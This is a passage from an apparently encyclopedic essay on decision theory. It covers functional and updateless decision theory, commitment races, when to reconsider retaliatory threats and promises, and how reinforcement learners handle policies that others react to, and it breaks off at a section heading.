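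This answers the claim that Eve's loss was unavoidable, but it doesn't show that cohesive decision theory is better overall. Meacham admits that the theory has odd results. In one case, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. The theory goes wrong here because it evaluates each strategy as though she would follow it throughout, which is dangerous for an agent that can't rely on itself to do so.

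### Cohesive, updateless and functional decision theory

Dai reached a similar rule by asking how to design an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input and returns an output. Other programs, including a predictor's, may contain the same algorithm or an equivalent one. Dai's algorithm considers how these programs would run if it returned each possible output, and picks the output whose results it prefers. The original version chose an output only for the input it had received. McAllister sets out the later version, which chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Choosing a mapping helps when copies of an agent have to do different things. Suppose two copies, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if one says A and the other says B. A copy that considers only its own label can't tell which letter to say, but both copies can find and follow a mapping that assigns A to 1 and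 B to 2.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that several physical systems may compute. Two calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Likewise, an agent's action and that of an accurate model of her both depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. In their functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of the function that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it in this way. Such an agent therefore cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who reasons exactly as she does. But she gives no weight to mere correlation, so she smokes in Greene's smoking case, where the underlying condition doesn't contain a model of her reasoning. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in an academic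 philosophy journal.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use diagrams of cause and effect to compare these theories. Each variable has an extra node for the mechanism that produces it, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision rule to both the act and the prediction. Causal decision theory considers changing only the act, which leaves the prediction as it was. A theory that considers changing the rule lets the act and the prediction change together. In symbols, the two theories maximise

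- causal decision theory: E[U | do(act), observations]
- updateless causal decision theory: E[U | do(rule)]

where E is an expected value and "do" marks something the theory imagines setting from outside. The second formula also leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call theories of the first type updateful and theories of the second type updateless. Either type can count evidential, causal or functional dependence, so there are six theories in all.

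| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

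The two versions of cohesive decision theory correspond to updateless evidential and updateless causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues group Dai's theory with functional decision theory, although they say he intended it to be evidential. They say functional decision theory chooses as it does with transparent boxes because it is updateless, rather than because of its unusual notion of dependence. The updateless causal theory makes the same choice but defects against the twin, because physically changing one agent's policy wouldn't change the other's. The theory would also take both boxes if the prediction came before the agent's birth and nothing about the agent could have caused it.

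In the retaliation example, only updatelessness matters. The defender's policy affects the rival through ordinary causation, so the defender should retaliate under all three updateless theories and hold fire under the other three.

Functional decision theory also has to say what would be true if a mathematical function had an output other than its actual one, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of this the theory's main drawback. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what it needs to know to apply the theory. They suggest updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute.

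MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none. Whether it performs the same calculation depends on what the sign means there, and he doubts that any further fact determines which algorithm a physical process runs. He also notes that a predictor might not model the agent, and might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. These are serious problems for functional decision theory, but the defender can follow the best policy without solving them.

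### The bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for sticking to the best policy even after seeing what is in the boxes. One is that an evidential agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because she would take both boxes if she saw the million, and the predictor would foresee this. She would be paying to avoid free information, like the agent who pays to fix its choice before drawing from Raiffa's urn, whereas a functional agent would not need the blindfold.

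Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave as though one had. Someone who agrees with Parfit will reply that only the precommitment brings the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares say their own arguments are persuasive because agents who follow functional decision theory end up with more utility.

MacAskill describes a case where following the best policy has a terrible result. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying it had predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

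Under functional decision theory, she should take Left. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. If her policy is to take Left even after reading such a note, the predictor will almost certainly foresee this and leave Left empty, so the policy's expected cost is D/10²⁴ dollars. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is greater than 10²⁶.

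MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. This rules out taking Left. It also requires the defender to hold fire after an attack, since the defender is then certain that it will get −100 if it holds fire and −110 if it retaliates. Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than separability because it applies only when no uncertainty remains, but it is enough to decide the retaliation example.

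A defender of the policy can answer that nearly everyone who has it saves $100 and never sees a bomb. MacAskill's story describes the one case in a trillion trillion where it fails. The principle behind his objection would also have the hitchhiker keep her $1,000, and a driver who could read her intentions would leave her to die. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues instead from subjunctive dependence. If the agent and the predictor compute the same function, then an agent who takes Left can expect the simulation to have taken Left too. But the simulation evidently didn't take Left in this case, since the bomb is there.

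Others reply that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real person $100. But that gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares about that person, and the reply drops the assumption that she is certain of the consequences. She might also doubt that the predictor is as reliable as stipulated, but that changes the example too. The most direct reply is to accept the verdict and say that she was extremely unlucky. Defending retaliation requires much the same reply, though the defender's bad luck is far less extraordinary and it loses only another 10.

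MacAskill also asks what functional decision theory is supposed to evaluate. A rule consequentialist judges sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best results. Policy selection is similar, and anyone who claims that its followers do better has to say whether the comparison is between agents, policies or acts. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* compares acts, and so holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

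### Which earlier standpoint

Paying the mugger is worth 4,950 when judged just before the coin toss, but −100 when judged just after it lands tails. A theory of policy selection therefore has to specify how far back the agent should go when judging policies. Fisher faced a similar problem in locating his critical point, but he was looking for a time when something could have shaped the agent's dispositions, whereas Meacham has to choose a set of beliefs.

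He considers three candidates. The first is an agent's first actual beliefs, which seem arbitrary because nothing makes them more authoritative than its last. The second, which he prefers, is the beliefs an agent ought to have before it has any evidence. The third is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation. If there is only one reasonable way to distribute belief before any evidence, the second option gives every agent the same starting point. If there are several, two agents with the same evidence and values might disagree about whether to carry out a threat because they started from different beliefs.

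These options can give different verdicts. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might give odd and even equal chances, which makes paying worth $4,950. But the usual rules of probability give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so an ideal agent without any evidence would already know that the digit was odd, which makes paying worth −$100. The rule therefore recommends paying only from a standpoint where the agent was ignorant of arithmetic as well as of the world.

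The same choice arises for values. Meacham's first formula uses the agent's initial utilities, so the person in the discounting example must keep to his plan of waiting for 15, even though he would now rather have 10. Meacham's second version uses an estimate of the initial beliefs but present utilities, so the person may take the 10. The two versions give the same result for the defender, whose values never change.

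Meacham reports a common complaint that agents should do what seems reasonable by their current beliefs, not their initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the complaint is circular. That reply is fair, but a critic can object without using the word "reasonable". The defender now knows that no threat could have deterred this rival. The critic can ask why the defender should make itself worse off for the sake of better results against rivals it knows it isn't facing.

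### Races to commit first

Policy selection works best when the other party only responds to the agent's policy. If both parties choose policies this way, each may try to make the other adapt. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide. Each demands a share, and they get what they demand only if the shares total $10 or less. If one commits to demanding $9 and the other learns this before choosing, the other does best by demanding $1. Each therefore wants to commit first, but if both commit to $9, neither gets anything. Writers on these theories call this a commitment race.

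In a commitment race, an agent that stops to work out what the other will do may discover a commitment that it has to give way to, so it has a reason to commit before it knows much about the situation. Policy selection lets an agent act as though it had committed earlier, even if it thinks of the idea late, but the other agent can do the same. If each can predict the other's policy, neither comes first in any useful sense. The formula for scoring policies assumes that there is already a fact about how the other agent would respond to each one, but here that response is what is in dispute.

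The defender's rival could use the same tactic by making itself impossible to deter. If the defender learns that the rival will attack whatever it does, its best policy is to neither threaten nor retaliate, which is worth −100, while doing both is worth −110. The defender might have prevented this with a policy of retaliating even against rivals that had made themselves undeterrable, provided the rivals foresaw that policy. Similar reasoning supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that functional agents resist extortion, since an extortioner has no reason to threaten someone he knows will never give in. But if he has already committed to carrying out his threats regardless, refusing only brings about the threatened harm.

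One possible remedy is to make unfair demands unprofitable. If the other agent demands $9 out of $10, an agent could accept the remaining $1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise refuse. The other agent then expects 0.55 × 9 = $4.95, slightly less than the $5 it would get from an equal split. The agent doesn't have to commit first for this to work, but the other agent must be able to predict the policy. One drawback is that both agents will sometimes end up with nothing. Agents with different ideas of a fair split might also keep punishing each other, each believing that the other is making unfair demands.

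### Decision theory or commitment theory

MacAskill wrote his critique because many people in the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to reasoning well, took functional decision theory seriously while academic decision theorists did not. The divide has persisted. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay by a sympathetic writer, reports that nearly all analytic philosophers sympathetic to the movement complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory.

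A recent proposal is meant to end the dispute by separating two subjects. Decision theory would study which act is best as things stand, and commitment theory would study what an agent should commit its later self to. The agent would make one general commitment now, to always act in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It would then pay the driver and the mugger and take Left in the bomb case, without anyone having to call burning to death rational.

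This makes the verdicts easier to accept, but it removes part of the difference between policy selection and resolute choice, because the agent now needs to have made a commitment in time. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that causal decision theory advises an agent to change how it will decide in future dilemmas but not in those already under way. An agent that first considers the matter after the coin has landed tails therefore has no causal reason to adopt a commitment that covers that toss.

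If the agent did commit itself earlier, it may still need a reason to keep the commitment now. A commitment that leaves it unable to do otherwise works like the retaliating machine. If the agent can still choose, loyalty to its past self might be a reason, but the defender's payoffs already include any value it places on that loyalty. Without such loyalty, the proposal comes close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

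Another recent argument is about using examples such as the bomb to judge decision theories. Meacham holds that a version of cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct answers. The opposing view is that a strong feeling that one should take Right is only a sign that there may be a reason to take it, which one then has to find and assess. If that is correct, neither the horror of the bomb case nor the appeal of paying the driver can settle the dispute. One would have to ask whether Guaranteed Payoffs is convincing in its own right, and whether the fact that a policy was best beforehand gives an agent any reason to follow it now.

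## When a triggered commitment should be reconsidered

Even if a defender has good reason to retaliate after an attack, it may have good reason to hold fire if it learns, for example, that its radar was faulty. Writers who defend following through allow for such cases. In a note to his 1994 paper, Gauthier lists three reasonable grounds for changing one's mind about an assurance. The agent may have been wrong about the situation when it gave the assurance, it may have to act in a situation significantly different from the one it reasonably expected, or its values may have changed. He left the details for another occasion.

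Discovering that the radar is faulty can justify reconsidering the commitment if the policy did not account for that possibility, but the attack itself does not, because the policy already covers how to respond to one.

A proposed exception can be tested by asking whether the defender would have wanted it before the rival decided, taking into account any effect on the chance of attack. An exception for all attacks fails, because it brings the defender back to −50. The test fits policy selection well, and a resolute chooser can use it when drawing up a plan. A sophisticated chooser needs it less, since it adopts only plans it will still want to carry out. Under Gauthier's 1994 criterion, a defender with a single rival should already hold fire after an attack, so the exceptions matter mostly for promises.

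### When the trigger is doubtful

So far the defender has always known whether it was under attack. Suppose it now relies on a warning system that detects every real attack but also raises an alarm in 4% of the cases where there is none. Retaliating on a false alarm starts a war and costs the defender 1,000. The policy of threatening, and retaliating at every alarm, is then worth

0.1 × (−110) + 0.9 × 0.04 × (−1,000) = −11 − 36 = −47

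This is only slightly better than making no threat. A sophisticated defender would have paid up to 39 for a machine that retaliated automatically, but the machine is worth at most 3 if it responds to these alarms.

Suppose a second, independent check cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.004. The check takes time, and the rival thinks it might gain an advantage from the delay, so the chance of attack rises to 0.12.

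| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss from attacks | Loss from false alarms | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Retaliate at every alarm | 0.1 | 11 | 36 | −47 |
| Retaliate only after the check confirms the alarm | 0.12 | 13.2 | 3.52 | −16.72 |

The check weakens deterrence a little but is still well worth having. It would be worth having even if it raised the chance of attack to 0.4. More than a quarter of all alarms are false, compared with fewer than 3% of those the check confirms.

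The defender can write this exception into its policy beforehand: "Retaliate if attacked, but only after the second system confirms the attack." If the check finds nothing, the defender keeps its commitment by holding fire. It can even tell the rival about the check, since the figure of 0.12 already includes the rival's response.

Resolute choice and policy selection may lead to different actions if nobody thought of the check until the alarm sounded. Under policy selection, the defender should still run the check, because the best policy would have included it. A resolute defender that planned to retaliate at every alarm first needs a reason to depart from its plan. It could argue that it meant to respond to attacks and treated the alarm only as evidence of an attack.

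The Soviet Union faced a doubtful trigger on 26 September 1983. Its early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radar did not confirm an attack. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently caused the false warnings.

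Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody can be sure what his superiors would have done with a different report. He doubted that there was an attack, as even a firm believer in retaliation could have, so he did not have to decide whether retaliating against a real one would be rational. But one of his reasons, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, would be risky as a published rule. If a rival knew that Soviet officers dismissed any warning of five missiles or fewer, it might begin with a small strike on the command centres. A rule of waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack would be harder to exploit, unless the rival could blind that sensor.

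### When the original reasoning was mistaken

Suppose the defender learns after an attack that an analyst had misread the evidence. Read correctly, the evidence implied that the threat would reduce the chance of attack only to 0.48, so the policy was worth −52.8 and making no threat would have been better. McClennen's case for keeping a plan depends on the plan having been the best one, so it gives the defender no reason to retaliate here. Policy selection based on the correct reading also favors not retaliating.

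A smaller mistake might not matter. If the correct figure was 0.3, the policy was worth −33, still much better than −50. Similarly, Gauthier's buyer should pay even though he offered too much.

Evidence that a rival ignores threats also doesn't reveal a mistake if the defender had already taken that risk into account. Suppose the defender thought there was one chance in ten that this rival ignored threats and would attack with probability 0.5 regardless, and that otherwise the probability of attack was the usual 0.1. The overall chance of attack was then 0.14, and the policy was worth −15.4. After an attack, the probability that the rival ignores threats rises to 0.05/0.14, or about 36%. The defender has learned a good deal about its rival but hasn't found an error, because the −15.4 already included this possibility.

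An agent that has to carry out an unpleasant commitment has a motive to find errors in the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Richard Holton discusses this danger for resolutions to resist temptation in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* He allows that people aren't weak-willed if they drop a resolution because they have become convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if the conviction is unreasonable. But he excludes convictions that merely rationalise the desire the resolution was supposed to defeat. The defender could apply this by asking whether it would have accepted the same evidence of a mistake before the attack.

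### When the other party could not respond

A threat cannot influence a rival that never hears of it. The same is true if an officer attacks without orders, or if the rival's leaders have lost control of their forces. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the defender's message goes astray, and that a rival that hasn't heard the threat attacks with probability 0.5. A defender that retaliates in every case expects

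0.95 × (−11) + 0.05 × 0.5 × (−110) = −13.2

If the defender makes an exception for rivals that never received the message, its expected payoff is −12.95. This is only 0.25 better than making no exception, because the exception rarely applies and saves only 10 when it does. But any rival could claim afterwards that it never received the message. If being able to make this excuse raised the chance of attack by informed rivals by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, the defender would do better without the exception. It should therefore accept only evidence that a rival could not easily fake, such as a cable cut before the message went out.

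This exception differs from one for rivals that no threat could have deterred. In the version of the example with three kinds of rival, every rival that attacks a sincere threatener is undeterrable, so an exception for undeterrable rivals would cover every attack. But the defender can learn from evidence other than the attack that its message never reached the rival. Policy selection can then prescribe different responses to informed and uninformed rivals. A resolute defender can also respond differently to them if its plan was to retaliate against rivals that defied its threat.

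The equivalent for a promise is that the other party did not rely on it. If the bank never heard the borrower's promise and would have lent anyway, the promise did nothing to bring about the loan. Holton observes in *Strength of Will* (2009) that we teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have promised, or have knowingly led someone to rely on them. He suggests that this may be a central moral skill. If nobody relied on the promise, the part about reliance doesn't apply, though the part about promising might.

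### When the agent's values have changed

Gauthier's list suggests that a change of values can be a reason to reconsider, but reconsidering may not change the answer. Suppose a new government takes office after the threat and cares about the civilians whom retaliation would kill. It values an answered attack at −400 instead of −110, while an unanswered attack is still −100. A sophisticated government would hold fire, as it would have under the old values. By the new values, the policy of threatening and retaliating is worth 0.1 × (−400) = −40, which is still better than −50. A version of policy selection that uses present values would therefore have the new government retaliate, unless it valued an answered attack at less than −500.

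Meacham's other version of policy selection uses the agent's initial values, so it requires the new government to retaliate however much its values have changed. Retaliation is harder to justify under resolute choice, because McClennen's bargain has to benefit the later self too, and a government that cares about foreign civilians may not think it gained from its predecessor's threat.

Some changes of values are foreseeable effects of the trigger. Someone who resolves to stop smoking makes the resolution because they expect to want cigarettes. Bales and Handfield (2021) give the example of the Cookie Monster, who surely may stand by a resolution he made to help him resist the temptation he now feels. They find this puzzling, because eating seems rational given his present beliefs and desires but irrational given his resolution. A new desire that the agent planned for is no more a surprise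 than the attack is to the defender. A new government's considered concern for civilians is harder to dismiss, since nobody adopted the policy to guard against it.

### Keeping the question closed

Bratman and Holton treat reconsideration as something an agent can do well or badly. Bratman thinks settling a question in advance is useful partly because it spares the agent from deliberating again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan if nothing is wrong with it. He also allows exceptions to his no-regret condition where the regret would be misguided. In later work he has suggested that where rationality requires sticking to a plan, it may also put pressure on the agent to change a preference that conflicts with the plan. A defective warning system is clearly a problem with a plan to retaliate. Bratman's no-regret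 condition counts against retaliation even after a real attack, so he gives the defender little reason to avoid reconsidering.

Holton separates reconsidering a resolution from revising it. An agent is irrational if it reconsiders, concludes that revising would be best, and carries on anyway. But it can be rational not to reconsider at all, even if reconsidering would have led the agent to revise. A resolute agent could then follow through without acting against its own judgment, because it would never have concluded that it should revise.

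Holton supports this with the case of an officer defending a ship. The instruments show an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The officer could wait, calculate the exact position and fire a single missile, but expects further attacks that will need attention. So the officer decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If the officer reconsidered at that moment, one missile might turn out to be enough. The plan was still sensible, because it used extra missiles to save time for other tasks. Holton concludes that a rational agent can form an intention that it would revise if it reconsidered, as long as reconsidering will not be rational.

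On this account, some resolutions should be reconsidered. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. After a day, the thirst is far worse than the person expected. Because the reason for the resolution was also trivial, carrying on would be stubborn. By this standard, a defender might reconsider if its loss from retaliating turned out to be far larger than the 10 it had planned for.

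Holton also has to explain how a resolution can make a difference. A smoker who has resolved to stop today seems to have a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette, while one who has resolved to stop next week has none. But Bratman objects to the idea that an agent can give itself a reason to do something merely by intending to do it, which he calls bootstrapping. One possible answer is that breaking a resolution weakens the smoker's willpower and her confidence in it. Holton thinks this matters but won't always outweigh the pleasure of the cigarette. He relies instead on the benefits of a tendency not to reconsider, an argument close to Gauthier's defence of ways of deliberating.

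Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, questions whether the tendency would work. On Holton's account, a resolution consists of an intention to act and a second intention not to let anything deflect the first. Liberman argues that a temptation strong enough to threaten the first will threaten the second equally. If wanting to see the next episode seems to give someone a reason to keep watching, and they can rationally keep watching only by reconsidering, the desire will also seem to give them a reason to reconsider. She proposes pairing the first intention with a desire rather than a second intention. She also quotes a simpler rule from the philosopher Brian Hedden: an agent that usually forms sensible intentions, and knows that temptation often prompts it to reconsider, should not reconsider without strong evidence that this case is different.

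Holton's defence fits the officer better than the defender in the retaliation example. He says his view doesn't make rationality too fragile if reconsidering is a complicated process. The officer would have to make a difficult calculation to reconsider, but the defender only has to notice that −100 is better than −110. It knew that before it made the threat, and it could hardly retaliate without being aware of it.

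Once the alarm sounds, the defender also has to investigate whether an attack is under way, while refusing to reconsider whether to answer one. An institution might manage this by giving the two questions to different people, but a single leader who is looking for reasons to doubt the alarm may find it hard to keep them separate. Holton (2017), in *We don't torture*, treats Barack Obama's use of that phrase as a statement of resolve and examines how such moral resolutions help people overcome the rationalisations that temptation produces.

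### When nobody had conceived of what happened

An agent assigns no probability to a possibility it has not thought of, and its policy generally does not cover that possibility either. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of such a possibility. They are concerned that advanced AI systems might hurry into commitments before thinking of everything that matters.

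Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Alice faces a driver who perfectly predicts her policy and chooses the best response to it. She gets 0 if she drives on and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other drives on, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to drive on no matter what the other driver does, because the other driver will predict this and swerve.

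Alice then sees the other driver coming straight at her, which was impossible under her model. She now considers for the first time that some drivers might be crazy and drive on whatever she does. Macé and colleagues compare two ways of responding. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility if it had thought of it at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that probability.

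Let c be the probability Alice should initially have assigned to the other driver being crazy. Driving on is worth −10c, since she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy driver. Swerving when the other driver drives on is worth −1 in either case. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10 and otherwise drive on.

An agent that fully updated on the evidence would swerve even if c was one in a hundred, because a crash is now the only alternative. An open-minded agent still cares about how its policy affects normal predictors. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without a full update.

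An open-minded agent can be exploited. Suppose c should have been 0.2. A normal predictor can foresee that if it drives on, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so it drives on and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising would let others exploit her. But she would then expect −2 by her revised probabilities, because she would hit the crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the rule can always avoid exploitation and also always be best from the revised starting point. They prefer the version that is best from that point, even though other agents can sometimes exploit it.

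A sophisticated chooser doesn't face this difficulty, because it considers only what can still happen. A resolute chooser could say that its plan never covered the new case. Gauthier's 1984 criterion would also let an agent drop its plan here.

Under open-minded choice, the agent has to choose a probability after the event, and Macé and colleagues leave open how. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when a new one is added. It doesn't determine how probable the new one is, and critics point out that becoming aware of it may itself affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. A defender that wants to hold fire after an attack could pick a convenient probability, or describe the attack in so much detail that nobody had conceived of exactly that event. A new possibility should count as a ground for reconsidering only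 if it affects which policy was best. An attack on an unexpected day of the week would not affect this, but the discovery that a third country can fake an attack by the rival might.

### Whether the power to reconsider defeats the commitment

One objection to all these exceptions is that a rival that knows the defender may reconsider will expect it not to retaliate. This is correct if the defender may reconsider on the grounds that retaliation would harm it, because that is true after every attack. It is also correct if the rival can cause or fake the exception, as with the lost message. A rival that cannot tell which exceptions the defender will accept may also assume that they are broad.

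The check on the warning system is different because it leads the defender to hold fire when there has been no attack, which gives the rival no reason to attack. The rival gains only from the delay and from any chance that the check will miss a real attack.

Such errors can be tolerable even when they are common. Suppose the people who check the alarms wrongly hold fire after one real attack in four, and that this raises the chance of attack to 0.2. The average payoff after an attack is then −107.5, and the rate of mistaken retaliation when there is no attack is still 0.004. The policy's expected payoff is 0.2 × (−107.5) + 0.8 × 0.004 × (−1,000) = −24.7. That is worse than the −16.72 of the more reliable check, but much better than the −47 of retaliating at every alarm. The result depends on how much harm mistaken retaliation does. If its payoff were −10 instead of −1,000, retaliating at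 every alarm would have an expected payoff of −11.36, and both checks would do worse.

The other party's interests limit which exceptions an agent can attach to a promise. In Gauthier's risky harvest, the farmer can't reserve the right to back out whenever he is unlucky. But the neighbour might accept an exception that seldom applied. The neighbour expects 9 from working alone and 10 if the farmer always returns his help, so he would still gain from a promise that the farmer kept in 95% of cases, which would be worth 9.5 to him.

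Predictability can still give an agent a reason to rule out reconsideration. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate than an open-minded one, which would make it a more effective commitment. In the false-alarm example, the machine retaliates at every alarm, so a rival can predict it without knowing how the defender's officers weigh evidence. However, this policy carries an expected loss of 36 from false alarms.

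## Learned policies with conditional responses

So far the defender has arrived at its policy by reasoning, but a policy can also come from training. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, to increase the expected total reward. The policy may come to include "retaliate if the rival attacks" even though nobody wrote that rule and the program never considered whether to adopt it.

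### Environments that do not react to the policy

The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the action taken, not on what the program would have done in other states.

This rules out the conflict because, as in the earlier proof, the program could switch to a better act in one state without changing its chance of reaching that state. An optimal policy therefore remains optimal at every state it leads to, provided the learner maximises expected reward and discounts at a constant rate.

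The model fails when others react to what they know of the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving gets good results. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they rarely take risks, drivers start cutting in front of them. This random trial measured the effect of driving carefully, but not the effect of being known to drive carefully. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a causal decision theorist could get the probabilities it needs from a trial like this, where acts are assigned at random and no predictor could foresee them.

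### Two learners in the retaliation example

Let r be the probability that the defender retaliates after an attack. Suppose the rival can tell what r is and attacks with probability 0.5 − 0.4r, which gives 0.5 if the defender never retaliates and 0.1 if it always does. The defender's expected payoff is

V(r) = −(0.5 − 0.4r)(100 + 10r) = −50 + 35r + 4r²

The slope of this function is 35 + 8r, which is positive for every r between 0 and 1. A learner that searches over whole policies might play many rounds at one value of r and then many at a slightly higher value. It would find that the higher value earns more, and would keep raising r until it reached 1.

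A standard policy-gradient learner plays a batch of rounds with its current policy and then makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than the alternative in the same state. The defender has a decision to make only in the rounds where the rival attacks, and in those rounds retaliating earns 10 less. The learner takes the attack rate as a fixed feature of its environment, so the slope it estimates is

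−10(0.5 − 0.4r)

This is negative for every r, so the learner lowers r to 0.

| r | Chance of attack | Expected payoff | Slope for whole policies | Slope with the attack rate taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −11 | 43 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −31.5 | 39 | −3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −50 | 35 | −5 |

The two slopes differ by 0.4 × (100 + 10r), the value of deterrence that the second learner leaves out. If the second learner starts at r = 1, each update improves its payoff when attacked, but its average payoff falls from −11 to −50. The decline speeds up because attacks become more common as r falls. In MacDermott and colleagues' terms, the first learner varies the decision rule and the second varies only the act.

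The same thing happens to promises, but faster. If the borrower in the loan example repays with probability r and the bank lends with probability 0.2 + 0.7r, a standard learner estimates a slope of −20(0.2 + 0.7r). At r = 1 this is −18, compared with −1 for the defender. The slope is steeper because a borrower that always repays gets a loan 90% of the time, so it has many chances to learn that keeping the money pays more. A search over whole policies would still lead the borrower to repay every time.

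That search works only if the other party reacts to each policy while the learner is trying it out. If rivals took a year to notice a change in r and each trial lasted a month, the trials would show only the extra losses from retaliating.

A standard learner can still acquire a commitment if the environment makes one available as a single action. Suppose the defender can switch on a machine that retaliates automatically, with no penalty for switching it on. The defender does this before the rival moves, and the rival can see whether the machine is on. Switching it on is an ordinary action with an average reward of −11, so the learner will come to prefer it to leaving the machine off, which brings −50. Like a sophisticated chooser, the learner ends up using an external device to bind itself because it would not retaliate unaided.

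### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove a more general result for value-based learners, which estimate the expected future reward of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They study environments where rewards and the next state can depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows the probability p with which the policy takes one box. Taking one box brings 10p on average, and taking both brings 10p + 5. Taking both boxes is therefore better by 5 under any given policy, but always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

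Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. Always taking both boxes meets this condition, unlike always taking one box. They show that a learner can settle only on policies that are strongly ratifiable in the states it visits infinitely often, provided its estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimates. Estimates normally become accurate if the learner never completely stops trying other actions. In the retaliation example, an attack still comes one time in ten when r is 1, so such a learner would keep being attacked and could settle only on holding fire.

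A learner that stops exploring too early can settle on other policies. If it always retaliates and never tries holding fire, it has no accurate estimate of what holding fire would bring. Bell and colleagues' weaker condition requires only that all the actions a policy takes are equally good, and any policy without randomness satisfies it. A trained defender might therefore keep retaliating because it never tried holding fire, rather than because training gave weight to deterrence.

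Some value-based learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't do this. As soon as it favours one city, the other starts to look better. Bell and colleagues also simulated learners that choose more randomly at first, then gradually less so, in a version where being caught in Aleppo is less bad than being caught in Damascus. If their randomness declined slowly enough, these learners reliably found the ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, of going to Aleppo two times in three. Learning from the values of actions can therefore work well even when the environment responds to the policy, but not in cases like Newcomb's problem or the retaliation example, where the best policy isn't ratifiable.

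Bell and colleagues did not study policy-gradient learners, but the calculation above gives the same result for one in the retaliation example. As one possible remedy, they point to learners that predict the value of a whole policy instead of the value of each action.

### Responses that training seldom reaches

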